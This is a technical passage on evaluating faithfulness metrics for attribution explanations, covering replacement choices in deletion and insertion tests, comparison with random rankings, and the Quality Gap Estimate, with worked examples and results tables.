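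An ideal replacement would remove all the information in a region and leave an input that the model can handle normally. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by how far the model's raw output scores fell, and normality by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also produced images further from the training data. Most were also not neutral, because the model usually still predicted some class with confidence when the whole image consisted of the replacement.

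Generative models can fill a gap with realistic content, but this may put back the information the evaluator wanted to remove. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation ranks the snow first. But when the evaluator removes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output barely changes, so the faithful explanation gets a bad deletion score.

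Picard and colleagues propose a replacement that depends on the model but not on the image. An optimiser searches for an image that makes all the activations in the second-to-last layer zero, so that only fixed bias terms determine the output. To keep the image fairly natural, the search holds the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. The resulting images differ greatly between models. This method gave a better trade-off than the fixed replacements, though Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. Their reasoning also has a gap, because an image can be neutral as a whole without each patch being neutral when pasted into a photograph.

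In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) take a much more favourable view of generated content. They remove random segments of an image and average the model's output for the original class as they do so. They treat a high average as a sign of reliable inputs, because the model can still use what remains of the image. Diffusion models, which generate realistic images, did best by this measure. Picard and colleagues would count the same high output as a failure to remove information. We can't tell who is right from the output alone, because it falls both when evidence disappears and when the input becomes confusing.

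Part of the disagreement is about what "removing" a feature means. Filling a region with generated content approximates what the model would predict if the region were unknown but the rest of the image gave clues to it. In this sense, removing one patch of snow among many changes the prediction little. A replacement that ignores the rest of the image doesn't use those clues, which makes it better for checking whether the husky classifier relies on snow. The first sense suits a doctor who wants to know how much a missing test result would have mattered, given all the others.

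### Which settings matter most

Evaluators who remove an image's pixels in segments, also called superpixels, must choose the number and shape of the segments and what replaces the removed pixels. Blücher and colleagues measured how much each choice changed the area under the random-removal curve, which is the average output described above and lies between 0 and 1. The figures are interquartile ranges, each the width of the middle half of the results.

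| Choice | Options compared | Variation in area |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | average colour, patches from training images, colours from the same image, smooth filling, diffusion model | 0.188 |
| Number of segments | 10 to 500 | 0.074 |
| Model | two ResNet50s with different training | 0.055 |
| Segment shape | squares, standard segments, object-like segments | 0.037 |

The choice of replacement matters more than twice as much as any other choice, though the choices also interact. Simple replacements such as the average colour work better with a few large segments, whereas generated content works better with many small ones. The two ResNet50s share an architecture, but one was trained with a newer procedure that used heavily altered images and had learned to ignore blank patches. One therefore cannot judge by eye whether a grey square is neutral.

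Blücher and colleagues then ranked several standard explanation methods under 40 combinations of replacement, segment number and model, using 100 ImageNet images. They got 17 different rankings with deletion and 23 with insertion. Picard and colleagues found steadier insertion rankings, but they varied only the replacement and used one model. As in Wang and Wang's experiment, a random ranking of segments scored better than the established methods on both deletion and insertion under the replacements that lowered the output fastest. Deletion ranked the methods consistently in setups where removing segments at random left the output high. Blücher and colleagues also propose combining deletion and insertion into a single score, the symmetric relevance gain, to reduce the dependence on the replacement.

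### Training on masked inputs

Another remedy is to change the model so that inputs with missing features resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues first compared five ways to remove words from text, using models trained in the ordinary way. They removed random words and measured how far accuracy fell. Using the mask token did well, as did setting the model's attention to the missing words to zero. Averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words did worst, often trailing the best option by more than 10 percentage points. Realistic content therefore does not always work best, although it did in the image experiments.

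They then trained new models on masked texts. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label and only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. The added copies doubled the number of inputs per batch, and accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 points.

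Explanations often scored worse on the new models. The comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues argue that the earlier scores were too high, because strange inputs make it easy to find a set of words whose removal sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Higher explanation scores are therefore not a good reason to prefer the ordinary model.

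The larger problem is that retraining produces a different model, so a bank cannot use it to evaluate explanations of decisions its original model made last year. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model once on randomly masked inputs and use it to evaluate all the explanation methods. They also cap the share of features removed in the test at the share removed during fine-tuning. To check the approach, they degraded explanations by known amounts and tested whether the scores ranked them in the correct order. Their metric recovered the order better than earlier ones did. But the scores come from the copy, and Hase and colleagues warn that a separate evaluation model may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to the original.

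Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores, so that its predictions on masked inputs match those on the full inputs. This takes far less computation than retraining, and in tests on medical images, text and tables it often reduced missingness bias more. However, their measure of this bias compares only how often the model predicts each class overall, so a corrected model could match those frequencies and still give wrong predictions when a particular feature is removed.

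*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model has trained on or been regularised for. A deletion test on a model that has never trained on masked inputs would not meet this definition.

### Picking settings to favour a method

With so many defensible settings, a researcher can choose the ones that make a favoured method look good. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show how easy this is in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They used a form of deletion, in which lower scores are better, to compare three explanation methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they replaced removed features with noise, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, came last with 25.2, behind Kernel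 SHAP (23.9) and plain gradients (20.2). When they used blurring instead, LRP came first with 19.3, ahead of plain gradients (23.0) and Kernel SHAP (24.9). Both replacements are common in the literature, so neither would look suspicious in a paper.

They also searched 18 combinations of settings for the one that most favoured a chosen method over the others. The combinations varied what replaced the removed pixels, how many pixels were removed per step and whether the attributions were normalised. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, plain gradients stayed ahead in every search, but one combination cut their lead over Kernel SHAP from about 3% to 0.6%. A researcher could do the same thing unintentionally by trying several settings and keeping the one whose results look most sensible.

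Their remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averages the ranks. Across their four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41 (0 is best). Averaging makes it harder for a method to win through one lucky setting, but testing every combination takes many more model runs, and Wickstrøm and colleagues note that someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. A list with five kinds of noise and one kind of blur would mostly reward methods that do well under noise. The average also hides cases like email A, where two replacements give opposite results because they make different comparisons.

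### A procedure for reporting scores

For most evaluations, a few precautions are enough:

1. Along with the metric, write down the replacements, the number and shape of the segments, and how much of the input to remove before computing any scores. Use the same settings for every explanation.
2. Choose at least two replacements that differ in kind, such as a constant colour and generated content for images, or zero and the average for word counts. If the explanation method itself fills in missing features, at least one replacement should differ from the one it uses. In a test by Blücher and colleagues, Shapley values scored 0.47 when their replacement matched the metric's and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. LRP scored 0.35, so the match inflated the lead but did not create it.
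3. Score a few random rankings under each replacement. If they beat every explanation method, the altered inputs are probably too strange for the scores to mean much.
4. Report the results for each replacement separately, even if one of them is inconvenient. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) likewise measures how its insertion and deletion scores change with the way of altering the image. If two explanations swap places, state which replacement favours which explanation, and call neither better overall unless there is a reason, fixed in advance, to prefer one of the comparisons.

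## Comparing a score with random explanations

Random rankings can expose a bad replacement, and scoring a few of them also gives a rough idea of where an explanation stands among the alternatives for its input. This works when the metric depends only on the ranking, because shuffled rankings are then a fair sample from the distribution over explanations.

### Three ways to report the comparison

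Keep the input, model, metric and replacement fixed. Shuffle the D features K times, score each random ranking exactly as the explanation was scored, and compute the mean r̄ and standard deviation s of the K scores. There are then three common ways to report the result:

difference = q(e) − r̄
standardised difference = [ q(e) − r̄ ] / s
percentile = share of the K random rankings that score below e, counting ties as half.

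Eiras-Franco and colleagues call the difference QRAND-K. All three require K extra runs of the metric. For pixel-flipping on an image with 49 segments, 25 random rankings require 1,250 extra model calls. Faithfulness correlation needs much less extra computation because the evaluator can reuse the stored changes in output.

The spam filter's emails have only six rankings each, so all six can serve as the references:

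| Explanation | Score q | Difference | Standardised | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A, best ranking | 0.450 | 0.050 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Email B, faulty ranking | 0.450 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Email B, best ranking | 0.550 | 0.100 | 1.22 | 0.83 |

(The best rankings fall short of 1 because each ties with itself, and email B has two equally good ones.)

The difference is in the metric's units, which makes it easy to interpret for one input but hard to compare between inputs. The best possible ranking of email B beats random rankings by twice as much as the best possible ranking of email A does. A small difference can also mean that no ranking would do much better. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) found much smaller gaps between explanations and random orderings on cluttered scenes than on photographs of objects.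 They suggest that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere.

Standardising corrects for the spread, but it can make a trivial advantage look impressive. For the untrained Avila network, an advantage of 0.01 is 10 standard deviations.

The percentile estimates the share of alternatives that score worse, whatever the shape of the distribution. But it ignores the size of the advantage and cannot distinguish between explanations that outscore all K references. Even if an explanation outscores 100 random rankings, up to about 3% of all rankings could be better (at 95% confidence). With ten features, that is over 100,000 rankings. It seems best to report the percentile with the difference and s.

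### From pixel-flipping to skill scores

Samek and colleagues helped establish the random baseline in a 2015 study. They replaced small squares of an image with noise, most important first, and plotted how far the classifier's output fell relative to a random order. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the process ten times to reduce random variation in the results. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three datasets.

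Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, later turned the baseline into a statistical test for judging metrics rather than explanations. They reasoned that a good metric should need few images to tell a real explanation from a random one. Their metric, IROF, is a form of deletion that removes whole segments. They compared plain gradients with random choice on 40 images. With the average colour as the replacement, the t-statistic was 5.44 for IROF and 2.10 for removing individual pixels. With black, it was 1.58 for IROF and 1.92 for pixels, so the advantage disappeared, although the paper describes IROF as more sensitive in every configuration. Telling explanations from noise is also weak evidence that a metric is valid, since a metric that only rewarded smooth heatmaps could do it too.

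Gevaert and colleagues drew one random attribution for each of 256 images per dataset and compared every explanation method's scores with the random scores. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not require normally distributed scores. It ranks the per-image differences by size and tests whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. On datasets of small grey images, most of the 14 methods scored significantly above random on nearly every metric. On larger images, the results depended more on the metric.

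Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, borrowed the skill score from weather forecasting to put metrics with different scales on a common one:

skill = (q − r) / (q* − r),

where r is the random explanation's score and q* is a perfect score. A skill of 0 means no better than random, 1 means perfect, and a negative value means worse than random. They applied it to networks that identify the decade of a temperature map, usually averaging over 50 maps. On faithfulness correlation, some gradient-based methods had negative skill.

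The perfect score used to calculate skill must be one that some explanation can reach. If we use 1 as the perfect score for pixel-flipping, the best possible ranking of email A has a skill of only (0.45 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.08.

The meaning of a skill score also depends on how the random explanation is built. Bommer and colleagues chose theirs to violate each metric's assumptions as badly as possible. For robustness metrics, they drew a new random explanation every time the input changed slightly, and every real method then had a skill score between 0.85 and 0.93. These scores measure how far each method is from a deliberately bad case, not how it compares with plausible alternatives. Eiras-Franco and colleagues left robustness metrics out of their random comparison because a random explanation doesn't come from an explanation method that could be tested.

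*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) compared explanations of grocery sales forecasts with random orders on 30 product series. On the insertion test, the explanations beat a random order by an average of 0.27, a statistically significant gap, but the standard deviation across series was 0.44. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the explanations did worse than random on about a quarter of the series. Some of those failures may come from lucky random orders rather than bad explanations.

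### How many random rankings are enough

If a share p of all rankings score below the explanation, the percentile estimated from K random rankings has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). When p is near 0.9, the standard error is about 0.06 with 25 random rankings and 0.03 with 100, so halving it takes four times as many rankings. With 25, an explanation whose true percentile is 0.9 could easily get an estimate of 0.80 or 0.96.

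The error in the difference comes from r̄, the mean score of K random rankings. Its standard error is σ/√K, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across all possible explanations. In the trained Avila network, σ averages 0.191, so the standard error is 0.191 with one random ranking and 0.038 with 25. Scoring each random ranking together with its reverse can reduce the error further for the same number of runs.

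The standardised difference has an extra source of error because s is also an estimate. If the scores are close to normal, one can convert the difference to a percentile, and with K = 25 this gives an error of about 0.05 near 0.9, slightly smaller than the error from counting. The gain is probably not worth assuming normality, especially with few features, since email B's three distinct scores are far from normally distributed.

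Comparing averages over a dataset takes far fewer random attributions per input than judging a single input, because the errors of independent random attributions partly cancel. The tests by Gevaert and colleagues used one random attribution for each of 256 images. If the scores of random attributions have a similar standard deviation σ for every image, their average has a standard error of only σ/16. One random attribution would be almost useless for judging a particular image, because its standard error is σ.

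### Sharing the references or redrawing them

When we compare several explanations of the same output, the number of random rankings, K, matters less than whether the explanations share them. We can draw K rankings once and subtract their mean score from every explanation's score, or draw K new rankings for each explanation.

With shared references, the subtraction is a constant. For any two explanations e₁ and e₂,

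[ q(e₁) − r̄ ] − [ q(e₂) − r̄ ] = q(e₁) − q(e₂).

The differences keep the order of the original scores, even with K = 1 and a very unrepresentative reference. Standardised differences also keep this order because they all use the same s. Percentiles never reverse the order, but they can create ties.

Drawing a new random reference for each explanation can change their order. In email A, the best ranking scores 0.45 and the ranking "free", "click", "prize" scores 0.375. If the best ranking gets a reference of 0.45 and the other gets 0.35, their differences are 0 and 0.025, so the worse explanation appears better.

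How often this happens follows from the variances. Take explanations at random from the full distribution, so that q has variance σ². The mean of K newly drawn references is independent of q and has variance σ²/K, so the difference has variance σ²(1 + 1/K). Its covariance with q is σ², because the references contribute nothing to it. Therefore

correlation between difference and q = σ² / [ σ × σ√(1 + 1/K) ] = 1 / √(1 + 1/K).

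The spread σ cancels, so the result is the same for every metric and input where the scores vary. If the scores are also roughly normal, Kendall's tau is (2/π) × arctan(√K).

| K | Error of r̄, in units of σ | Error of a percentile near 0.9 | Correlation with q, redrawn | Kendall's tau, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | not useful | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
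| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.995 | 0.94 |

A tau of 0.5 means that redrawing a single reference puts a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order. With shared references, tau for the difference is 1 in every row.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues report that QRAND-K preserves the order of q imperfectly, so their experiments must have redrawn the references. On one localization metric, their inverse comparison improved on QRAND-1 by 0.500 in Kendall's tau and 0.309 in Spearman's rho. Since neither statistic can exceed 1, QRAND-1 reached at most 0.500 and 0.691. The normal approximation predicts 0.50 and 0.69. The imperfect ordering therefore comes from redrawing the references, not from random comparison itself.

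The table is also optimistic for the comparisons people usually make. It applies to explanations whose scores vary as much as those of random ones, but the leading methods may have similar scores. If their scores vary only a quarter as much, redrawing gives a tau of about 0.16 with K = 1 and 0.76 with K = 100.

Sharing references among explanations also takes less computation. Comparing 14 explanations of one output with 25 references takes 39 runs of the metric if the explanations share the references and 364 if they don't. An evaluator who expects to test more explanations later can store the reference scores with the input. Choosing between explanations of one output doesn't require references, since the raw scores already rank them. Evaluators use references to judge whether even the best explanation is much better than average.

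Sharing references does not help when comparing different inputs, because each input has its own distribution of scores and its own error in r̄. With one reference each, email A's explanation could get a reference of 0.45 and email B's a reference of 0.35. The differences would then be 0 and 0.10, although the true values are 0.05 and 0. Using the same shuffled order for both emails would not reliably fix this, since an order that scores well on one may score badly on the other. The error of this comparison is √(σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K), which is 0.09 for K = 1 and 0.018 for K = 25. Ranking inputs by how well their explanations do therefore requires a fairly large K, even if ranking methods doesn't.

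If a metric uses the attribution values and the random references are shuffles of each explanation's own values, different explanations have different references, so the amount subtracted is no longer constant. Drawing all the reference values from one fixed distribution, such as numbers between 0 and 1, lets explanations share the same references again. For the faithfulness estimate, the true average over shuffles is known to be 0, so subtracting a sampled average only adds noise.

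### Whether random rankings are too easy to beat

Critics often object that scoring above random proves very little. Eiras-Franco and colleagues note that random explanations are often worse than those from existing methods. Gevaert and colleagues expect a method to outscore random explanations on nearly every image, so they use the share of images on which it does only to compare methods with each other.

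A score's percentile among random explanations depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose a model's output rises by a total of 0.8 as the features are restored, with each feature adding a fixed amount. If these amounts follow an exponential distribution, a few features matter much more than the rest, and the best possible insertion score is about 0.2 above the random average, however many features there are. But the standard deviation of random scores is about 0.8/√(12D), where D is the number of features. This is 0.033 for 49 segments and 0.001 for 50,000 pixels. A poor explanation that scores only 0.004 above the random average, or 2% of the best possible advantage, would be at about the 55th percentile among random rankings of the segments but above the 99.99th among random rankings of the pixels. Real networks are not additive, but the example shows that a poor explanation can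 reach a high percentile on a large image.

Samek and colleagues found that gradient-based heatmaps did worse than random rankings on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, but better, at least initially, on images from the dataset the classifier was trained on. Random removal can also lower a classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the features' importance, as Wang and Wang's speckled photographs showed. A random ranking should therefore at least use the same segments as the explanation.

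In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used ROAR and found that gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) did no better than random explanations. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better. This result is weaker evidence against the basic methods than it seems, because ROAR tests their explanations on a retrained model, not the one they explained. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR results are also sensitive to processing of the attributions that is unrelated to the model.

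Hooker and colleagues also included a stronger baseline, the Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image without using the model. Rieger and Hansen tested the same filter on a network that classifies skin diseases, with these IROF scores (higher is better):

| Heatmap | IROF score |
|---|---|
| Random | 19.2 |
| LIME | 23.2 |
| Plain gradients | 25.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29.2 |
| Sobel edge filter | 30.3 |
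| Guided backpropagation | 33.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 35.2 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 35.3 |

Every method scored above random, but three scored below an edge detector, which traces outlines in the image without using the network. Those three methods' explanations may still contain information about the model, but their scores don't demonstrate it.

There is a good case for comparing an explanation with both random rankings and edge maps. Random rankings show where the explanation stands among all possible ones, and replacing them with stronger alternatives would distort that estimate. An edge map, such as one made with a Sobel filter, tests whether the explanation is more useful than a guess from the input alone. For tabular data, a comparable baseline could rank the fields by how far each value is from that field's average in the training data.

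## Comparing a score with the inverse explanation

A single random ranking is a noisy reference, and averaging the noise away takes many more runs of the metric. Eiras-Franco and colleagues propose using one carefully chosen reference instead, which is the same explanation with its ranking reversed. The difference between the two scores is the Quality Gap Estimate, or QGE:

QGE(e) = q(e) − q(e_inv),

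where e_inv is the inverse explanation. If an explanation ranks the features well, it should score high and its inverse should score low, so the gap should be large. A gap near zero suggests that the ranking is no better than a typical one.

### Building the inverse

The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the features by attribution.
2. Reassign the attributions in reverse order. The feature with the largest value gets the smallest, the feature with the second largest gets the second smallest, and so on.
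3. Run the metric on the original and on the inverse, with the same model, input, output and removal procedure.
4. Subtract the inverse's score from the original's.

The paper's example is the attribution [0.1, −0.1, 9.0, 4.0]. The third feature has the largest value and the second has the smallest, so they swap values. The first and fourth features also swap, which gives [4.0, 9.0, −0.1, 0.1]. With an odd number of features, the one with the median value keeps it.

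Multiplying every attribution by −1 also reverses the ranking, without any sorting. This is enough for pixel-flipping and other metrics that use only the ranking. But it changes the attribution values, so Eiras-Franco and colleagues advise reassigning the original values instead if a metric requires values within fixed bounds.

Negation fails with metrics that use absolute values, such as monotonicity correlation, because the inverse gets the same score as the original and QGE is always zero. Quantus, a toolkit of explanation metrics, has an option to take absolute values before scoring, which would cause the same problem with other metrics. Reassigning the values in reverse order can also fail. The attribution (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), which by absolute size ranks the features 2, 1, 3 instead of 3, 2, 1. Taking absolute values before reversing the order solves this.

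Ties can also keep the inverse explanation from fully reversing the ranking, and they are common because many features get an attribution of exactly zero. For example, reversing the attributions (0.1, 0.3, 0.3) gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.1). A sorting routine that breaks ties by position might rank the features 3, 2, 1 before the reversal and 2, 1, 3 after it, which puts feature 2 ahead of feature 1 both times. It is safer to break the ties once, at random, and then reverse the complete ranking.

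### A worked example

Suppose three features add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a model's output, which is 0 when all three are missing. If an explanation ranks them in that order, the outputs during pixel-flipping are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Eiras-Franco and colleagues divide the sum of the outputs by D, which gives a score of 2.3 / 3 = 0.767. The inverse explanation gives the outputs 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and scores 0.567. QGE is the difference between the two scores, 0.2.

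The average score of all six rankings is 0.667, so this explanation is 0.1 above average, and QGE is exactly twice that distance. The same is true of the other five rankings:

| Contributions in ranked order | Score q | Inverse's score | QGE | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.567 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.733 | 0.600 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
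| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.633 | 0.700 | −0.067 | −0.033 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.733 | −0.133 | −0.067 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.767 | −0.200 | −0.100 |

In an additive model like this one, the scores of an explanation and its inverse are always equally far from the average, on opposite sides. QGE therefore orders all the rankings correctly, and half of QGE is comparable to a difference from random explanations.

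QGE also distinguishes the two emails. Both explanations score 0.45, but the inverse explanation scores 0.35 for email A and 0.45 for email B. QGE is therefore 0.10 for email A and 0 for email B. One extra run per email is enough to show that email B's explanation is only average.

For pixel-flipping, QGE equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, because the inverse's insertion score is the same as the original's deletion score. Anyone who has already computed both scores only needs to subtract them. Eiras-Franco and colleagues consider the work of Blücher and colleagues, who also combine the two curves, the most similar to their own, but present QGE as more general because it can also be used with metrics that have no deletion form.

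### Three requirements

Eiras-Franco and colleagues set three requirements for a relative quality score:

- **Standing:** a user should be able to tell from the score whether an explanation is above average, average or below average.
- **Order:** if one explanation has a higher q than another, it should also have a higher relative score.
- **Cost:** the score should take little computation.

QGE meets the compute requirement because it takes two runs of the metric, the same as a comparison with one random explanation. For pixel-flipping with 49 segments, the second run adds only 48 model calls, because both runs include the empty and full inputs.

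The order requirement is harder to meet. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, shifting every explanation's score by the same amount preserves the ranking. QGE subtracts a different number for each explanation, so it can change the order. In the four-feature model with strong interactions, for example, the attribution with the worst insertion score has the best QGE score.

On standing, Eiras-Franco and colleagues argue that a large gap between the scores of an explanation and its inverse leaves room for many random explanations to score between them. They also computed QGE for every possible ranking in two small datasets and found that the values were centred on zero. This would happen with any metric without randomness, even if QGE had no relation to quality, because every ranking's inverse is also included and has exactly the opposite QGE. They acknowledge that a positive QGE shows above-average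 quality only if QGE also preserves the order of q, so most of the case for the method depends on the order requirement.

### Tests on every possible ranking

The most thorough test used Avila and Glass, two tabular datasets with ten and nine features. The researchers trained a small neural network on each, reaching test accuracies of 99% and 77%. For five inputs from each dataset, they computed the pixel-flipping score of every possible ranking of the features, replacing removed features with zeros. They compared the order of these scores with the order given by QGE and by QRAND-K, for K from 1 to 10.

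QGE's Kendall's tau with the original scores averaged 0.70 on Avila and 0.74 on Glass, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for both. This means it ordered 85% of pairs correctly on Avila and 87% on Glass. Eiras-Franco and colleagues report that QRAND-K needs more than six random explanations to do as well.

That figure may be slightly too high. By Spearman's rho, QGE did better than up to four random explanations on Avila and up to five on Glass. The normal approximation in the previous section also gives about four draws for a tau of 0.70 and about five for 0.74. The scores may not be normal, and five inputs are too few to be sure, but even four draws would require four extra runs instead of one.

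The researchers did not directly measure how often QGE puts an explanation on the wrong side of the average. If the scores are roughly normal, it does so as often as it misorders a pair, which means about 15% of rankings on Avila, compared with 25% for one random reference. Most of these mistakes would involve explanations close to the average anyway.

### Images and text

For larger inputs, the researchers sampled 10,000 random rankings for each of 25 inputs per model. They tested on one text dataset (20newsgroups) and three image datasets. For ImageNet, they used five networks and usually ranked square blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, or superpixels. They report only the gain, QGE's tau minus QRAND-1's tau.

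The gains should be compared with the tau of 0.5 that a single redrawn reference gives. This value holds even if the scores are not normally distributed, because the two references differ by more than the two explanations only half of the time, and even then the order is right half of the time. On the small datasets, subtracting the reported gains from QGE's tau leaves 0.502 for Avila and 0.499 for Glass, which confirms the value.

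The largest possible gain is therefore about 0.5. The last two columns below add the gains to 0.5 to estimate how well QGE did.

| Data and features ranked | Gain in tau | Tau of QGE | Pairs in correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avila, 10 fields | 0.198 | 0.70 | 85% |
| Glass, 9 fields | 0.241 | 0.74 | 87% |
| 20newsgroups, words | 0.090 | 0.59 | 80% |
| MNIST, single pixels | 0.214 | 0.71 | 86% |
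| CIFAR, 4 × 4 blocks | 0.054 | 0.55 | 78% |
| CIFAR, single pixels | 0.054 | 0.55 | 78% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 blocks, five networks | 0.108 to 0.150 | 0.61 to 0.65 | 80% to 83% |
| ImageNet, single pixels, five networks | 0.016 to 0.040 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 76% to 77% |

All the gains are positive, and Eiras-Franco and colleagues call the results in the main experiment a substantial improvement. That description seems fair for MNIST and the tabular data. On ImageNet superpixels, QGE achieves less than a third of the possible gain. On single ImageNet pixels, the gain is close to zero: QGE orders 76% or 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 75% for one random reference.

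The paper attributes the larger gains on superpixels to higher-quality explanations. This isn't very convincing, because the rankings were random in both cases. It also doesn't fit CIFAR, where the gain was 0.054 with both blocks and single pixels. The number of features can't fully explain the gains either, because MNIST has 784 pixels and one of the largest gains.

### Random rankings and real explanations

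Almost all the rankings in these tests were random, not the output of an explanation method. Eiras-Franco and colleagues used random rankings because real explanations take a lot of computation and there are too few explanation methods to give statistically significant results. They also grouped the rankings for ten inputs from the small datasets by score, to test QGE at different levels of quality. Both QGE and QRAND-K ordered the better rankings more accurately than the worse ones, and the difference was larger for QGE.

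This is a good reason to expect similar results on small tables, where the complete list of rankings includes the best possible one, but a weaker reason for images. In the previous section's additive example, the best possible ranking scored about 0.2 above average. The best of 10,000 random rankings would score about 0.13 above average with 49 segments, but only 0.004 above with 50,000 pixels. A sample of random pixel rankings therefore contains almost no rankings as good as a decent explanation.

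The single-pixel results should probably be read in this light. They show that QGE can barely order nearly identical, mediocre rankings correctly, which few users need to do. They don't show whether it correctly orders explanations from, say, Integrated Gradients and LIME on the same pixels.

The comparison with QRAND-1 also makes QGE look better than it is when there are several explanations of one output, because they can all be compared with the same random ranking and keep their exact order. Comparing 14 explanations takes 28 runs of the metric with QGE, but only 15 with one shared random ranking. QGE is most useful when there is one explanation for each of many inputs and the evaluator has time for only one extra run per input.

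### How the network affects the result

QGE's advantage might have depended on the strange inputs that zero replacement can produce. To check this, Eiras-Franco and colleagues followed Hase and colleagues and trained further networks on inputs with missing features, replaced by zeros in one case and by each feature's average in the other. They also tested a network whose training they stopped early and one with no training at all. The spread is the standard deviation of the pixel-flipping score over all possible rankings, averaged over five inputs, as Eiras-Franco and colleagues report it:

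| Network | Avila: accuracy | Avila: spread | Avila: gain in tau | Glass: accuracy | Glass: spread | Glass: gain in tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.99 | 0.191 | 0.198 | 0.77 | 0.198 | 0.241 |
| Trained with averages as replacements | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.288 | 0.63 | 0.070 | 0.314 |
| Trained with zeros as replacements | 0.80 | 0.085 | 0.247 | 0.63 | 0.052 | 0.267 |
| Stopped early | 0.75 | 0.105 | 0.315 | 0.60 | 0.168 | 0.191 |
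| Untrained | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.434 | 0.23 | 0.007 | 0.173 |

QGE did slightly better on the networks trained with missing features, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from strange inputs. But these networks were much less accurate than the originals, so they may differ in other ways too.

The spread differs far more than the gain, so the size of a QGE means little unless the spread is known. For example, a QGE of 0.1 on Avila means the explanation is about 0.05 above average, which is a quarter of a standard deviation for the fully trained network but about 0.6 standard deviations for the networks trained with missing features. Scoring a few random rankings would give a rough estimate of the spread, but it would use up some of the computation that QGE saves.

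QGE also preserved the order of the scores best on the untrained Avila network, with a tau of about 0.93, so preserving the order does not show that the scores are useful. The untrained Glass network had the smallest gain of the five, so there is no simple relationship between training and how well QGE works.

### Other metrics

QGE works with any metric that scores an attribution. Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested four faithfulness metrics on ImageNet, using 1,000 random explanations and two networks. They also tested five localization metrics on CMNIST, a dataset based on MNIST digits, using 10,000 random attributions. The last column below gives the average score of random explanations, which follows from each metric's definition if the random attributions are not negative.

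| Metric | Gain in tau | Average random score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.142 and 0.102 | depends on model and input |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.007 and 0.009 | 0 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.368 and 0.397 | 0 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.353 and 0.374 | 0 |
| Attribution localization | 0.500 | region's share of the image |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.501 | region's share of the image |
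| AUC | 0.496 | 0.5 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.089 | region's share of the image |
| Top-k intersection | 0.015 | region's share of the image |

(The paper labels the gain "PA" for three of the faithfulness metrics, but its caption calls it Kendall correlation. It can't be a gain in the share of correctly ordered pairs, because that could not exceed 0.25.)

Three localization metrics reach the maximum gain or come very close. The reason is clearest for AUC, the chance that a random pixel inside the region of interest has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. Reversing the ranking changes AUC to 1 − AUC (0.7 becomes 0.3, for example), so QGE is always 2 × AUC − 1 and ranks explanations in the same order as AUC. A similar relationship holds for the two metrics that measure the share of attribution inside the region, if the attributions are evenly spread.

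QGE adds nothing to AUC. Random attributions have an average AUC of 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is known to be above average without computing an inverse. The random averages of the faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation are also known in advance, so QGE adds nothing to them either. Pixel-flipping is the only metric in the table whose random average has to be estimated by running the model, so QGE is most useful there, but its gains are modest.

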